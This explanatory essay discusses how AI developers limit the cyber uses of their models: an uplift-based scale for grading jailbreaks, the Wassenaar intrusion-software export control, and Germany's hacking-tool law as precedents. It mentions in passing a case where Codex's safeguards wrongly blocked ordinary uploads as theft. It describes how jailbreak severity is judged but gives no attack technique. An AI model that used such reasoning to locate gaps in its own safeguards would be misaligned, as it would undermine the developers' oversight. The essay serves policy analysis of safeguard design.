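Suppose attackers have a 45 percent chance of completing one task with a model and a 40 percent chance with free tools. On a harder task, they have a 20 percent chance with the model and a 1 percent chance with free tools. A company that restricted the tasks its model did best would block the easier one, where the model's uplift over free tools is only 5 percentage points. If it restricted the tasks with the most uplift instead, it would block the harder one, where the model adds 19 points.

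Anthropic applies this idea in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Existing tools include vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other widely available models. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0, even if anyone could find and use it.

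On this scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Java logging flaw Log4Shell would have counted as serious in December 2021 but gets the lowest grade today. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the grade differs only because the alternatives to using the model have changed.

A jailbreak with no uplift can still play a part in a harmful attack. A company that never updated its logging tool could suffer a severe break-in by someone who used an AI model to find Log4Shell. But the attacker could have used a free scanner, so blocking the model probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

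The answer also depends on who the attacker is, because experts and beginners have different alternatives. Anthropic's scale gives the most weight to jailbreaks that help experts, and lowers the score if an attacker needs expertise to sort the good results from the bad. An expert gains nothing from a model that runs a familiar scanner, but a beginner who has never used a scanner might gain a lot. There are presumably many more beginners than experts, though each beginner can usually do less damage.

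Uplift also makes each company's decisions depend on its competitors' decisions. Suppose only two companies have a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, and both block that use. Each restriction matters because an attacker can't turn to another model. If one company stops blocking it, the other's restriction prevents almost nothing and mostly annoys its own customers. The effect of a restriction therefore has to be judged against the least restricted model that is widely available.

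### Why the restriction has to keep changing

A restriction based on uplift blocks whatever other widely available tools can't do, so what it blocks changes as those tools improve. Such a rule would have blocked the discovery of Log4Shell in 2021, but it wouldn't now, because other tools can do it. The company has to keep testing other models to know what its own rule blocks.

After Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and that adversaries could reach Mythos's level by November or sooner. By August, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was broadly comparable to Mythos. A rule written in April against using Mythos-level vulnerability discovery would have been partly obsolete four months later.

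Revising a rule takes time too. Suppose open-weight models match a restricted ability after six months, and a company then needs three months to test them and retrain its filter. During those three months, the filter stops defenders from doing something that attackers can already do with the open-weight models.

Meanwhile, new closed models gain abilities that no other model has, so the company also has to add to the list. At any moment, it restricts roughly what its own model can do and the best alternative can't, so it would have nothing left to restrict if the alternative caught up.

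AI developers seem to accept that they have to keep revising these judgments. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, advises companies to update their threat models regularly, partly because growing dual-use capabilities can change the balance between attackers and defenders. A company can revise its judgments by retraining a classifier, but governments have tried to draw much the same line in law, which takes years to change.

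### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013, its 41 members added a control on "intrusion software" because they were worried about governments that bought surveillance tools and used them against activists and dissidents.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition of intrusion software had two parts. A program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program followed outside instructions.

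The countries controlled the systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange malware samples.

Bratus and colleagues objected that this definition, which classifies software by what it does, confuses a technique with one of its uses. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts and changes the normal running of other programs. An attacker might want to do that, but engineers do it to patch, monitor and debug software. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how Windows ran. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but Bratus and colleagues thought a short list could never cover everything defenders needed.

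They also thought sharing samples wasn't enough. Researchers make progress by sharing tools that automatically find flaws and generate exploits. The control covered these tools, which help researchers decide what to fix first.

As an alternative, they proposed controlling software that sends data out of a computer or network without its users' or administrators' permission. This control would have fitted the original worry about surveillance much better. It would do little to restrict exploit development, because an exploit can give an attacker control of a machine without sending any data anywhere. Applying it also depends on knowing whether permission was given, which often isn't clear from the code, as OpenAI found when Codex's safeguards mistook ordinary uploads for theft.

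### From the 2015 draft to the exemptions

The US Commerce Department proposed its version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015). Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. The draft explicitly covered some penetration testing products, as well as proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The department would normally have refused a license for anything with "zero-day exploit capabilities" (the ability to exploit flaws that have no patch yet), but it expected to issue broad licenses for some customers and countries.

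The draft drew almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register (2021). Many complained that it covered more than the government intended and inaccurately described what the government meant to control. Others objected to the burden of getting licenses for legitimate business, or warned that the control on technical knowledge could cripple security research. A researcher might have needed a license to explain to a foreign software company how someone could exploit its product.

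Instead of amending the draft, the government went back to the other Wassenaar countries. Moussouris and other experts helped renegotiate the wording. Hinck (2018) reported in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the group agreed on exceptions for research in December 2017. The new text made it clearer that the control on tools covers only those that command and control intrusion software. It also exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to a cyber incident.

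The United States adopted a revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain that the rule doesn't control exploits themselves, and that a researcher can privately send one to a foreign company without a license. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies only if the recipient is responsible for getting the flaw fixed and the exchange is for that purpose. Publicly available software is outside the rules, which is a crude version of restriction by uplift.

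One example shows how far the rule had moved away from regulating software by its function. A security professional needs no license to train a business partner's incident response team in a country subject to stricter US controls, but does need one if officials from that country's government also attend and receive controlled software or information. The training material is the same in both cases, so the license requirement depends on who receives it.

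The rule does far less harm to defenders than the 2015 draft because it also considers the user and the purpose, but applying it requires knowing both. An exporter typically knows its customers and can ask a lawyer about an unusual sale, but a filter on an AI model may have to allow or block a stranger's request within a few seconds.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

Germany restricted computer programs based on their purpose. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007, made it a crime to prepare for certain hacking offenses by making, obtaining or sharing computer programs whose purpose is to commit them. The maximum penalty at the time was a year in prison.

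Lawmakers knew the wording could cause trouble. Stuckenberg warned in *Stellungnahme*, an expert statement on the bill, that people can use harmless everyday programs to commit these crimes, so a program must not fall under the law just because it is suitable for crime. The government answered that dual-use tools wouldn't be covered, but many people who worked with them weren't reassured.

Three people complained to Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), and *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) describes their situations. One managed penetration tests and sometimes used malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor who gave students security tools and expected that a few would misuse them. The third used Linux and worried that installing nmap, a common network scanner, was now a crime.

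The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program has no single clear purpose, because its purpose depends on how someone uses it. Germany's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, agreed and added that attack programs are indispensable for security testing.

The court declined to hear the complaints in May 2009, but it read the law narrowly enough to give the complainants most of what they wanted. It held that section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit these crimes. That intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. It isn't enough for a program to be suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The professor's tools and nmap therefore fell outside the law.

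The penetration tester's malware probably had a criminal purpose, so the court also looked at what he meant to do with it. Because he tested systems with their owners' consent, he wasn't preparing a crime, even if other people on the forums he used were.

Under the ruling, two programs that work in the same way can have different legal status, which avoids the mistake that Bratus and colleagues found in the Wassenaar definition. But nearly four years later, draft recommendations for a parliamentary inquiry still mentioned uncertainty at security companies and universities (Bundestag, 2013). People may avoid legitimate work if they aren't sure that a prosecutor will see their intentions as they do.

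### Applying these tests to AI models

A general coding model would presumably be a dual-use tool under the German court's test. Its developer expects some people to misuse it, much as the professor did with his students, but didn't build it to commit crimes. The test would fit some of the model's output much better, such as finished ransomware, which has an obvious criminal purpose. Anthropic's list of prohibited products is therefore close to what the court had in mind.

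Intent is still much easier to use for punishment than for prevention, because a court can read emails and question witnesses months after the event. A classifier checking a request like "fix this code" has no such evidence, and nobody has committed a crime yet. Blocking all exploit development on Fable avoids guessing intent, but it defines the restricted work by function, and so it also restricts penetration testers, as the Wassenaar control did.

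A restriction defined by user can exempt those testers, and tiers of verified access do this in much the same way as the revised export rule. But the category of user has to relate to the risk. The June 2026 controls restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it would have had to turn away a German maintainer fixing his own program, while an American criminal could have kept his account.
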